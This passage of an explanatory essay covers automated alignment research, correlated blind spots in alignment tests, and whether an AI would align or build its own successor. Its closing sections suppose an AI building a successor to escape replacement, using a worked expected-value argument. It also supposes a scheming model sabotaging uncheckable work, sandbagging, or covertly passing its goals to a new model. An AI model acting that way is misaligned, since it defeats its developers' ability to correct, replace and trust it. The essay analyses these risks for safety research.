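Adding up the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is misaligned, and runs three tests. An aligned model always passes, while a misaligned one passes each test 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, a model that passes all three has about a 0.1% chance of being misaligned. If the tests share a blind spot, so that any model that fools one fools them all, the chance is about 9%. A developer who wrongly assumes the tests are independent would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90, even if each test result is correct. AI researchers that share training may make this worse by producing a lot of evidence with the same blind spot.

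Scientists make such mistakes in ordinary research too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment researchers might not correct such a mistake until after somebody has deployed a dangerous system.

In its strongest form, this argument would imply that nobody can check any alignment research until it fails. The experiment on ten failures is good evidence against that, since its agents made measurable progress on alignment with feedback about every half-hour. Bowkis and colleagues don't claim this much, and neither does Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now helps to shape Claude's constitution at Anthropic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he is most hopeful about alignment research that people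 can check with experiments or formal proofs. He thinks more conceptual research is harder to evaluate, but that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work on how to evaluate it.

AI systems could study how to judge AI research or the system that produced it. For example, researchers could hide a known mistake in a long argument about AI safety, ask several AIs to debate the argument in front of a person, and measure how often the person finds the mistake. AI agents could run thousands of such experiments to improve the debate format. Someone would still have to judge whether success at finding planted mistakes predicts success at finding natural ones, so this approach reduces unchecked judgement but probably can't eliminate it.

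The ten-failure experiment supports the first half of Carlsmith's plan, that AI can do the checkable work, but doesn't test the second half. Before the agents began, people had in effect solved much of the specification problem by deciding which ten behaviours were bad and choosing tests for them. The choice of tests mattered a lot, because methods that the agents developed against a single test didn't generalize. An early version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version refers more modestly to evaluations chosen in advance, which is fairer because fallible people chose the benchmarks.

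Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no test to improve against when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have written one. Progress could also slow down where tests exist but take a long time to run. An agent can do 96 half-hour training runs in two days, but if a failure appears only after three days of work, 96 runs one after another would take more than nine months. Capability research has slow experiments too, but if its quick tests remain useful for longer, AI could speed it up more than alignment research.

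In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith accepts that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate. He therefore thinks it is extremely important that people can hold back capabilities, even if automated alignment research succeeds. He sees scheming, in which an AI secretly works towards its own goals, as another problem. A scheming AI could do excellent work where people can check it and sabotage the rest.

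### Whether an AI could align its own successor

A misaligned AI might have the same difficulty as its makers in aligning the AI it builds. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI capable of building a stronger one would often have good reason not to, because the stronger one might not share its goals. (He says readers can take words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how the AI would act.) Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design a better replacement for itself.

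Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and tries to align its successor in the obvious way, by copying its own reward function. If that function rewards the AI only for paper clips it makes itself, the copy will reward the successor only for paper clips the successor makes, and the two will compete for metal.

Sharing a reward function that counts both machines' output doesn't help either, because of the generalization problem. Suppose the original AI always made its clips by bending wire and came to value bending. A successor trained with the same rewards might discover that casting clips in moulds is quicker, and come to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but the original would consider it a disaster because it cares about bending, not the number of clips. To pass on its goal, the original would have to find it among the billions of numbers in its own network, which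 human researchers can't yet do for large models.

Salib expects an AI to learn to recognize the danger of building a successor it can't align before it learns to do cutting-edge AI research, and to learn to align a successor last. If he is right and the AIs get to decide, AI progress should pause at around human level. During the pause, an AI would know how to build a more intelligent system but not how to give it the right goal. He also thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can.

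His argument is weakest where an AI can copy itself. People who want a machine to share their values have to describe those values or teach them by example. An exact copy of an AI has all its learned goals, including those that nobody can read, so the AI doesn't have to specify them. It could run a thousand copies, or move to faster chips, and get much more done without training a successor. Good similarly suggested letting the selfish machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

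Salib replies that copies with a goal such as "maximize the metal that I bend" would be rivals, and that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. Anthropic has found some support for the second point, in that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Still, an AI could limit the risk by deleting each copy after a short task. Salib concedes that faster hardware would be a fairly low-risk improvement, but thinks people might notice if an AI had to build a chip factory to get it.

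Copies could also help with the harder job of training a more intelligent successor. A person can read only a small fraction of what a new model writes, but thousands of copies of the old model could read all of it and judge it by the old model's standards. This is an advantage over human developers, though a successor that was good at pretending to meet those standards might still fool the copies.

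An AI might have reason to build a successor even if the successor probably wouldn't share its goals. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 10% of what it wants if it does nothing, because its developers will soon replace it. A successor would achieve 90% if it shared the AI's goals and nothing if it didn't. Building the successor is the better bet whenever the chance that it shares those goals is above 10/90, or about 11%. If the AI didn't expect to be replaced and expected to achieve 80% by itself, the chance would have to be above about 89%. Salib's argument therefore works best for an AI that is safe from replacement, but companies replace their models often.

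An AI that learned to align its successors might not help people, because it would align them to its own goals. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, published on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways we would like. For example, a machine that values bending metal would treat a loss of interest in bending as a flaw to fix.

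A more practical objection is that people can use AI to improve AI even if it doesn't want to improve itself. Sonnet 5 trained the early version of Opus 4.8 because researchers gave it that job. If a misaligned model had a similar job, and had the reasons Salib describes to worry about its successor, it might refuse, which would at least be a useful warning. But it might also do the work badly on purpose, or try to pass its own goals on to the new model while appearing to follow instructions.
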